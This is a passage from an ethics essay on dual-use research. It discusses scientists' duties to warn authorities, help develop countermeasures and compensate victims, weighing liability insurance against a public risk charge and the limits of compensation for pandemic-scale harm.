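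Scientists have a duty to warn authorities partly because of what they know. An official may not realize that an order for some ordinary chemicals is alarming, while Vera may not know that the customer has a violent past. This is one reason Ehni wants scientists and government to share the task through joint bodies. Warnings can hurt innocent people, so a foreign name or an odd question is not enough to justify one. Fear of blame may also keep scientists quiet. Williams-Jones warns that using "dual use" as an accusation can create a culture of silence, and scientists are less likely to report a concern if warnings are treated as confessions.

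Helping to build defences goes further than Ehni's second duty, though he considers whether a scientist should continue the research to find countermeasures. Vera knows the method better than anyone, so she may be the best person to develop a test for the poison. Since she also helped to create the need for one, it would be wrong for her to refuse a week's work on it because she finds it dull. But she needn't give up the rest of her career, and she shouldn't do the work if poisoners would learn more from it than doctors would.

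### Insurance for laboratories

The remaining duty is to compensate victims. Few researchers could pay much themselves, and Farquhar and colleagues propose arranging the money in advance. One version would require laboratories doing certain dangerous work to buy liability insurance, which would pay people hurt in an accident. In the other, a public body would estimate the risk, put a price on it, and charge the laboratory. Either way, the grant would have to cover this expense, so funders would compare a project's scientific merit with its full cost to society.

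Both versions are meant to make research institutions bear risks that they now pass on to other people. In 2007, badly maintained drains led to an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England. Nobody could show that any particular party was negligent, so prosecutors could not seek damages. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and food prices rose. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators may have to make laboratories liable even when they were not negligent. This fits the lesson of the cabin, because the farmers lost as much as they would have if someone had been careless.

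Insurance is necessary because a university may not have enough money to pay for a disaster. Lawyers call such defendants "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful. An insurer who would have to pay has a reason to estimate the risk accurately and to charge laboratories less if they use safer equipment. But laboratories would stop reporting accidents if every report raised their premiums, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding such increases. They also want laboratories to pay the first part of any claim, because people who are fully insured may become careless.

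Insurance is poorly suited to misuse. If a terrorist used a published paper, the courts might spend years deciding whether its author was liable, and fear of such cases might deter harmless research. The public charge avoids this problem because the laboratory pays before anything happens and nobody has to trace the attack to a particular paper. But the charge compensates victims only if the government also sets up a fund for them.

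### When the harm is too large to compensate

The charge for risking a pandemic depends on figures that scientists dispute. If a life is valued at $5 million, even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, 1,700 expected deaths per laboratory per year, implies an annual charge of $8.5 billion, which no laboratory could pay. Fouchier estimated that an infection in his laboratory would spread less than once in 33 billion years. At that rate, the charge would be under $250,000 a year even if each outbreak killed 1.6 billion people.

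Insurers can't cover the worst cases at any price, because a pandemic could bankrupt even the largest of them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that liability would need a limit. Their model is the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators of private nuclear plants liable without proof of fault and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Under a later version, the operators must also jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond their own insurance, but they don't have to set the money aside.

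A limit on cover that makes insurance possible also makes the premium far too low to reflect the harm. Suppose each laboratory were insured for up to $10 billion. If its yearly chance of causing a pandemic were between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, the expected payout would be $1 million to $10 million a year, which some institutions could afford. But if the pandemic killed 17 million people, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, $10 billion would come to about $590 per death.

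More money would solve only part of the problem. A daughter can't be replaced the way the hiker can replace a window, and after a pandemic many of the people with the strongest claims would be dead. Taxpayers, who would also be victims, would have to finance most of the payments. It would also be hard to tell who had died of the escaped virus if a natural one was spreading at the same time.

A researcher therefore can't justify risking a catastrophe by promising to pay for it afterwards. The duty to compensate still makes sense for a technician's family or the forty families in Vera's town, and a public fund could meet much of it. For a pandemic, the money would do more good beforehand, while the people at risk are still alive to benefit. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the charge on laboratories could help pay for preparations against accidents and attacks.
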